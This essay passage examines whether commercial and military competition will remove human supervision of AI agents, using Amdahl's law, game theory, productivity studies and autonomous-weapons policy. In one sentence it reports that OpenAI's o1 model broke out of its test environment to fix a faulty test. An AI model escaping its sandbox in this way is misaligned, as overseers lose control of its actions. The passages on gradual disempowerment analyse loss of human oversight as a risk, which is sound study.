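Anthropic had no regulator to satisfy, but it had to keep customers who could have bought another company's coding agent. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of commercial pressure to eventually remove people from almost every job. One of their premises is that agents acting alone will outcompete tools that only assist people. If so, a firm that keeps people in charge of its agents, even for good reasons, will lose business to firms that don't.

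Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems will mostly assist people in the short run, because they can't yet do whole jobs. Their claim is about what happens once AI systems can do whole jobs.

### People as the bottleneck

In their room-cleaning example, human effort is the bottleneck, because even the best vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room to push it.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar point using Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person's work takes up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if human oversight causes half of a trading program's delay, faster software can at most double the program's speed. Gwern calls this a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading.

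The law also implies that removing the person saves a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. Suppose a machine takes 54 minutes to do a task and a person takes six minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If a new machine does the task in 5.4 minutes, dropping the check saves 53%.

Waiting for human approval matters most where each job is urgent. Elsewhere, a firm can start other jobs while one waits, and its limit is the cost of supervisors' time. Barnett and colleagues compare a person using a vacuum cleaner with an unsupervised robot, but leave out a fleet of robots with a supervisor. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour to run and a supervisor costs $40. If one supervisor looks after 20 robots, supervision adds $2, or 40%, to each robot's hourly cost, and a rival without supervisors could easily undercut the firm. If one supervisor looks after 200, it adds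 20 cents, or 4%. Better robots need less help, so each supervisor can look after more of them and supervision costs less per robot. But a supervisor of 200 robots has only 18 seconds an hour for each, which may be too little to control them.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, who in 2011 had distinguished tools from agents. Both work out the best action, but a tool shows it to a person, while an agent takes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought that programmers could separate choosing an action from taking it in nearly all software, and that a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. This was an early version of the claim that autonomy can be separated from capability.

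Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People want results more than advice, just as someone who asks for directions would rather arrive without driving. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

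Chess shows that a human check can go from helpful to harmful. But chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because the rules are fixed, the result is clear and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. Gwern suggests that human pilots, too, may no longer make airliners safer overall. The European study of single-pilot flights gives a reason to doubt this, since its researchers found nothing that could fully replace pilots' checks on each other.

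Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a question and what to look up. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice, and that it may do better when actions help.

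These arguments support giving a system freedom in how it learns and reasons, which is different from letting it act on the world without approval. AlphaGo needed to make millions of moves against itself, but in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones on the board. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Nobody had approved each recommendation under the old system either, so YouTube gained by changing the software's objective without changing oversight. The logical argument also helps those who want limits, because an agent that can restrict itself to advice can also wait for permission.

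*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes a subtler route to greater autonomy. Suppose a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal. The person's resources include the AI system itself, so the best plan may well be to let the system do the work. The person could refuse that advice, but would have to accept a worse plan.

Developers may also get more initiative than they ask for. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If this argument is right, a developer who wants a tool can't rely on the model to behave like one and has to enforce limits with other software. The supplement also gives a simpler explanation for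 the spread of agents, which is that AI companies build them because users want them.

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This claim is more modest than the one Barnett and colleagues make, because stronger pressures can outweigh a permanent one.

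### Many sensible delegations

So far the argument concerns one firm and one task. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think people could permanently lose influence over their own societies if firms, governments and individuals all hand over decisions to AI for good reasons. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its instructions.

They expect competition to start the process, because firms that keep strict human oversight would be slower and make worse decisions than firms that hand control to capable AI systems. Regulation may add to the pressure, because employers must follow minimum wage, safety and social security rules for workers but few equivalent rules for software. People will also invest less in skills they expect machines to take over. For instance, a law firm that stops training junior lawyers may have no senior lawyers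 ten years later who can check the AI system's work.

Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that institutions have always needed people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and some reason to listen to them. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive.

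Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people whom the economy no longer needs moves the problem from one institution to another. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can still buy things, but they lose the economic power they had over the government, and it gains economic power over them. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but decide less and less. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

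This is a forecast, and so far labour's share of American GDP has stayed roughly stable for over a century, through the spread of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, which left people other work to move into, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also require people to keep delegating for years after the effects become visible, while voters still have the legal power to stop. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, and say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They suggest ways to detect it, such as tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and how many major corporate decisions they make.

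In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose autonomy even if AI systems always acted in their best interests. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. Once machines reliably choose better, deciding for oneself means accepting worse results, and people who stop deciding lose the skill. Krook assumes that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. This is hard to accept for small decisions, since people hire accountants without feeling diminished. His point about skills is more persuasive, because a hospital can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone only if someone there can still do the work.

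Both accounts hold only if resisting the pressure to reduce human involvement is a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist it "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Whether that is true depends on what happens to a firm that keeps supervising its agents when its rival stops.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar services using AI agents, and each must decide whether people will supervise the agents. The profits in this example are illustrative. If both firms supervise, each earns 3. If only one drops supervision, it cuts its costs and takes customers from the other, so it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, prices fall and accidents increase, so each earns 2.

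Each firm then does better by dropping supervision, whatever the other does. Doing so earns it 4 instead of 3 if its rival supervises, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival doesn't. Both therefore drop supervision and end up with 2 each, down from the 3 they had before. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

Now suppose a government charges firms 1.5 for operating agents without supervision. If its rival supervises, a firm earns 2.5 by dropping supervision and 3 by keeping it. If its rival has dropped supervision, the firm earns 0.5 by doing the same and 1 by supervising. Supervision is now the better choice in either case, so both firms supervise and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would work, because without it a firm gains 1 by dropping supervision.

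Accidents could have a similar effect without a government. Suppose there is no charge, but a firm that drops supervision alone has accidents that reduce its profit from 4 to 2.5. A firm whose rival supervises will now supervise too, since 3 is more than 2.5, but a firm whose rival has dropped supervision will still drop it, since 2 is more than 1. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With these figures, a firm does better by supervising only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to supervise. An industry could therefore abandon supervision simply because all its firms had heard that autonomy was inevitable.

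| Situation | Both supervise | Only one drops supervision | Both drop it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 3 each | 4 for the firm that drops it, 1 for the other | 2 each | Both drop it |
| Charge of 1.5 on both firms | 3 each | 2.5 and 1 | 0.5 each | Both supervise |
| No charge, costly accidents | 3 each | 2.5 and 1 | 2 each | Both supervise or both drop it |
| Charge of 1.5 on A only | 3 each | If A drops it: 2.5 for A, 1 for B. If B drops it: 4 for B, 1 for A | 0.5 for A, 2 for B | A supervises, B drops it |

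The last row shows what happens when B is outside the jurisdiction that levies the charge. B drops supervision whatever A does. A still does better by supervising, but it earns 1 while B earns 4. Without the charge, each would have earned 2. The charge keeps human supervision at A but halves A's profit and doubles B's. That gives A good reason to lobby against the charge or move abroad, which is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described.

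A government could instead charge firms according to where they sell. If B makes half its sales in the jurisdiction, it pays half the charge, so the full charge has to exceed 2 before B will supervise everywhere. Because autonomy is often just a setting, B might supervise its agents only for customers in that market. That would still protect the people the government is responsible for, except from harm that crosses borders.

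A rule that covers only A works better when accidents are costly. If they are costly enough that B would earn only 2.5 by dropping supervision alone, B will supervise as long as it expects A to. The charge guarantees that A will supervise, so B does too, even though the charge doesn't apply to B. A country acting alone can therefore lead an industry to supervise if firms are mainly afraid of being the only one to do so, but not if each firm would drop supervision whatever the others did.

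Firms might also sustain supervision without a charge because they compete year after year. If each firm supervises only as long as the other does, a firm that stops gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. A firm that values next year's profit at more than half of this year's therefore does better to keep supervising. But this works only if each firm notices when the other stops, and a firm can't easily see how another has configured its agents.

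The game omits customers. If dropping supervision lowers prices, customers may gain what the firms lose in profit, so the game can't show that supervision is better for society. It shows only that competition can make firms drop supervision they would rather keep, and that quite small changes in profits can prevent this.

### Liability, insurance and trust

Legal liability could serve as the charge instead of a tax. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 3% chance each year of causing harm worth 50, and the courts make the firm pay for it. The expected cost is 1.5, the same as the charge in the game. But a firm worth only 20 can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is 0.6 and it will drop supervision. Liability therefore works best on large firms that can pay for the harm they cause.

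Compulsory insurance can keep firms from dropping supervision, provided that insurers charge less when people supervise the agents. If the premium is the same either way, the firm pays it and still drops supervision. Insurers can also inspect what they insure, as boiler insurers began to do in the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded. But to set a fair premium, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses with and without supervision, which takes years of claims to learn.

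Customers can punish accidents too, but they may punish the wrong firm. Suppose that dropping supervision leads to accidents with an expected cost of 1.5 in lost sales. If the firm responsible bears all of it, its profit falls from 4 to 2.5 and it would rather supervise. If customers lose confidence in both firms equally, it loses only 0.75 and still earns 3.25, while the careful firm's profit falls from 1 to 0.25. The risk of losing customers' trust therefore encourages supervision only when customers can tell the firms apart. Standards could help them do so, for example through the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, and would give insurers and courts something to check. But if a standard required only an approval button, a firm could easily meet it without much supervision.

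Drago replies to the premise differently, arguing that as companies try to replace their workers, those workers will pay for tools that help them stay competitive. He calls this demand a countermarket. Far more individuals would buy such tools than companies would buy full automation, so the tools' developers could learn faster and cut costs, as makers of solar panels did. Businesses also tend to buy on fixed cycles, which slows down companies that sell automation to them.

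Drago admits that this may not last. People can buy these tools only while they have incomes, so if automation gets far enough ahead, the countermarket could shrink before the tools become competitive. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2025 he could describe agents as stumbling and assistive tools as clearly more useful, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

Even if Drago succeeded, AI would not necessarily be less autonomous. He proposes giving each person a model trained on their own data and values, with billions of these models completing tasks and trading information for their owners. This might keep people earning, but the models could still act without their owners' approval. He also proposes building systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. These would keep people in charge more directly, since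 a scientist has to decide what to do with each prediction.

### What firms have gained so far

If agents already had an overwhelming advantage, firms that used them heavily should be increasingly outperforming the rest. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI at their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenues of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The share of respondents who said AI had contributed at all to operating profit stayed at 37%.

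The flat profit figure is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. It measures how many organisations report some effect, so it could stay flat even if the effect grew at those that already had one. Competition may also make organisations pass the gains on to customers. When both firms in the game drop supervision, each earns less than before, but neither can afford to restore it. A better test would be whether organisations without agents are losing customers or closing, though a survey of existing organisations would miss those that had closed. Still, smaller organisations aren't behaving as if their survival depended on agents.

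Other results from the survey fit poorly with the idea of agents replacing whole workforces:

- **Jobs:** 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this. For the coming year, 39% expect it.
- **Costs:** One in five said that operating costs had made their organisation limit its use of AI. The price of each unit of text that models process has fallen, but organisations process so much more of it that their bills have grown. A thousand robots for a thousand rooms may be cheaper than a thousand cleaners, but they aren't free.
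- **Oversight:** Tinkoff and colleagues call 6% of respondents "high performers" because they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. These respondents were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output.

The firms that report gaining most seem to use more agents and think harder about supervising them, which is some evidence against the prediction that strict oversight will hold firms back. But there were only 92 high performers, and a firm that has decided when it needs a person has also decided which work AI can do without one. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and respondents judged their own benefits.

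Software gives a more direct test because researchers can count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Quartz (2026) reports that they combined the public data with internal records from Microsoft. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, counting "commits", the batches of changes programmers save to a project. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

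By these totals, autonomous agents added about 17% to commits, which rose from 140% above the starting level (2.4 times as many) to 180% above it (2.8 times as many). Interactive agents had added about 71% to the level reached with autocomplete. So most of the gain came from tools that work alongside a person, at least in data that ended by May 2026. Autonomous agents were the newest of the three, and their share may grow as programmers learn to use them.

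Much less of the extra work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers produced about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think that human work elsewhere in the process held back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that it is hard to replace one with the other. A simple formula with that elasticity shows how strong the limit could be. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, then

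output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI effort rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the result may be close to the 30% increase in releases only by coincidence.

Barnett and colleagues could cite this result as quantitative evidence for their room-cleaning argument. If people are the bottleneck, replacing them should release the other gains, but that depends on what the people are doing. An agent might take over testing and reviewing code, but that wouldn't give customers more time to use apps or more reason to want them. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

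A later study, *From Conversation to Contribution* (July 2026), found even less when it compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Average monthly commits per project fell from 19.2 to 7.7, but the agents may not have caused the drop, since activity had been rising beforehand and many projects go quiet after a busy period. In its main group of projects, the study found no reliable jump in activity after adoption, and the later decline was not statistically significant. The study followed projects, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed developers, who may have spread their extra work over more projects.

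The advantage of agents acting alone is therefore decisive only in a few fields, such as high-frequency trading, where the harm from waiting for a person outweighs the benefit of their judgement. The advantage is growing in programming, and large companies are buying more agents. For most firms, it remains unproven, because the surveys and studies mainly compare organisations that use agents with those that don't. Testing the premise would require comparing firms that let agents act alone with firms that supervise them.

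A small advantage is also easier to offset. In the game, a charge of 1.5 works because a firm gains only 1 by dropping supervision. If better agents raised that gain to 3, a government would have to double the charge just to match it.

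## Can states keep people in charge of weapons?

A government can make firms pay for dropping human supervision, but no higher authority can do the same to governments. States may also gain more than firms from speed, because a slow weapon can lose a battle. They also find it harder to check on one another than on firms. During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for its operator's approval, which may depend on a few lines of code. Weapons are therefore the hardest case for the view that people can keep autonomy below what the technology allows.

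The US government has the most detailed public definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target, so even a simple weapon can be autonomous. The Turkish news site News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all, and many military drones aren't autonomous weapons. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

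### One drone, several decisions

On a small drone that carries explosives and hunts tanks, software could fly the drone to the area, find vehicles in the video, choose one to attack and steer the drone into it. The drone's designers can automate some of these jobs and leave the rest to the operator.

| Setting | Navigation | Recognising vehicles | Choosing the target | Final approach | Autonomous weapon? |
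|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | No |
| Autopilot | Software | Operator | Operator | Operator | No |
| Assisted attack | Software | Software | Operator | Software | No |
| Supervised attack | Software | Software | Software, but the operator can stop it | Software | Yes |
| Independent attack | Software | Software | Software | Software | Yes |

The directive calls the assisted version semi-autonomous. In such a weapon, the directive reserves only the choice of target for the operator. Software may identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and decide when to fire.

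An operator can also choose a group of targets. A drone ordered to attack six particular tanks on a road is semi-autonomous, but one ordered to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. The same software could carry out both orders. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions.

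Military pressure to automate the choice of target is strongest where there is no time to ask a person. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who has to approve each shot has five seconds for each. Navies have used guns that can respond automatically, such as the American Phalanx, since around 1980. These guns are easier to accept because their targets are missiles, but automated air defence can still kill people. In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen.

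### Autonomy in current wars

Weapons with autonomous functions have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A News cautions that it is often unknown how autonomous the weapons were in a given attack. A video of a drone hitting a truck, for example, doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

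The best-documented use of autonomy in Ukraine is in a drone's final approach. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, often just before the drone arrives, so some drones can lock onto a target the operator has picked and steer themselves for the last few hundred metres. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. These drones match the assisted version in the table, so they aren't autonomous weapons by the American definition. However, once a drone can recognise and follow a tank by itself, letting it choose the tank takes comparatively little extra engineering.

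Russian and Ukrainian forces also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but its use shows that armies under extreme pressure may find a substitute for autonomy.

In Gaza and Lebanon, public concern has centred on software that finds targets for people to approve. An Associated Press report, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), describes how American technology companies helped Israel track targets while the number of civilians killed soared. That raised fears that the tools had contributed to the deaths of innocent people, but the timing alone doesn't establish how many of them would have died without the software. If a system suggests targets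 faster than people can examine them, a person may approve every strike without having much influence over any of them.

The clearest report of an autonomous attack dates from 2021 and remains disputed. In it, a United Nations panel of experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way.

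The Russian outlet Life.ru reports in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* that a US military document says fully autonomous systems may be needed because future wars will be fast and rivals are making progress in AI. It also reports that a Pentagon official denied that the technology in use today selects and engages targets by itself. This is a second-hand account from a rival state. The official was presumably referring to attacks rather than defence against missiles, since guns like Phalanx do select and engage targets by themselves in automatic mode.

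### What the American directive requires

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but never defines "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into an area that contains only enemy tanks might satisfy the directive without approving any individual strike.

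The directive does make such a weapon harder to develop and use. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or request more input. Lawyers must review it, and testers must try it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If its developers substantially change its algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs a new review.

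Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyberweapons or mines.

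These rules bind the department's own staff and forces, and the department can rewrite them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and found that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. Breaking Defense, from the other side of the debate, reported that the revision made the approval process clearer for weapons developers but imposed no major new limits. Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. The review may have deterred developers, they may have built only exempt weapons, or the reviews may have been secret. When campaigners asked in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

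The 2023 text may soon be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Under the memorandum, AI systems should respect the chain of command and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop and would not require anyone to approve a strike beforehand.

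The department is reorganising around autonomous systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army has ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance and "fires", the military term for artillery and missiles, with a target of fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued further deadlines two months after Hegseth's announcement. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes plans to choose a commander by early January. Congress could still slow the project, as the article also reports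 doubts about whether the House of Representatives will support the command.

### Thirteen years of talks

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have still agreed sometimes, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

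States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several meetings. Ukraine, where drones are central to the war, was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї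 під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Early on 21 November, after all-night talks, the delegates agreed that the experts would spend two more years developing an "instrument" and would recommend whether to make it binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The experts now have to produce a text, which is a real change, but the agreement only requires states to keep working on it and does not require them to alter any weapons.

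The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has been much more favourable. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against a similar one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind even the states that vote for them.

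The Geneva treaty has only 128 members, so at least 35 of those 163 states must be outside it. All 163 could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after the Geneva talks had produced only weak restrictions. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China never did, but the treaty still led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines and made the weapon disreputable. It held least well among countries that expected to fight one of those three powers. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving.

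### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement is a political declaration, not a treaty, so a president could abandon it without breaking any law. It doesn't provide for inspections or define "control". It also doesn't limit the use of AI in the early-warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way.

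Still, it may last better than a rule about drones, because an agreement that nobody can verify works best when breaking it would bring little advantage. Whatever the other side does, a government doesn't want its own software to start a nuclear war by mistake. It also gains little by launching a few minutes sooner if it has submarines that would survive an attack and could strike back. A navy facing ten missiles, by contrast, has no time to spare.

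### Anthropic's two restrictions

States buy much of their AI from private companies, which might set their own limits on its use. In 2026, while negotiating a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and the department maintained that a private company should not constrain military action.

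When the talks failed, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this label under the statute. Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views and had given it no chance to respond. The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms.

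The courts have split because the department relied on two laws:

- **The law on sabotage:** Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. This law defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her March comment that, if the department had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that she also found it telling that the government had kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a risk.
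- **The broader procurement law:** On 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes Bloomberg Law, explains that this law covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt the use of a system, whether or not they mean harm. The majority accepted that commanders might reasonably worry that Claude would refuse a lawful task. It also decided that the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

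After the September decision, both rulings stood, so the department could exclude Claude under the broader law but not under the sabotage law.

The dispute shows that a supplier can keep its own product out of a use it objects to, but may lose the customer. No court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions, but the rulings also didn't stop the department from building autonomous weapons with someone else's model. Trump's June memorandum makes it easier to do so. It tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, allows them to adapt open-source models or build their own, and requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign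 Relations, introducing an assessment of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz, says many people see this as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

Anthropic had some power for a while because its software was hard to replace. The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week, described Claude as "deeply embedded" in military systems and reported that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. That use also shows how narrow Anthropic's restrictions were, because the company objected to weapons that choose their own targets but left the armed forces free to use Claude for much other wartime work.

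Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software firm, which is a good reason not to let firms decide how a country fights. But Anthropic was refusing to sell something, and the government could still do the job without it. A law passed by Congress would be a more legitimate way to settle the matter than a contract or a memorandum, and it would bind both the department and every supplier.

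### A ban, regulation or existing law

The most prominent supporters of a ban want it to cover only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has a similar position. Under such rules, a ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles.

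They argue partly that machines may lack the judgement needed to follow the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A surrendering soldier and one reaching for a rifle may look much alike on camera. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments, and worries about who would be accountable. It also warns that armed groups and criminals could obtain these weapons. Some supporters object to any machine choosing to kill a person, however accurate it is.

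One reply is that people make these mistakes too, especially when they are tired, frightened or angry. If a machine made fewer, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. That is a serious reply to the argument about judgement, but nobody has published evidence that an autonomous weapon does better than soldiers in a real war. It also doesn't answer people who object to a machine making the choice at all. A more practical problem is that a drone built to attack trucks will kill the people inside them. If the ban leaves out vehicles, it will miss much of what drones do in Ukraine, but if it covers them, it will lose support among states at war.

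People who prefer regulation would let autonomous weapons operate within limits on targets, area and time. An example with invented figures shows why the area matters. Suppose software recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a battlefield with 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it would attack 495 tanks and five other vehicles, so 1% of its attacks would be mistakes. On a busy road with ten tanks among 1,000 vehicles, it would attack about ten tanks and ten other vehicles, so half its attacks would be mistakes, even though the software is equally accurate in both places. Restricting the weapon to the battlefield might therefore protect more civilians than a large improvement in the software.

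Regulation has to be specific to work, because a treaty that asked only for "appropriate" judgement would permit almost anything, as the American directive may. Even a precise limit would be hard to enforce against an enemy. Investigators can take apart a captured drone and perhaps find out whether it can choose targets, but the other side can install different software the next day. Investigators might do better to look at what the weapons hit, since repeated strikes outside a permitted area would be visible.

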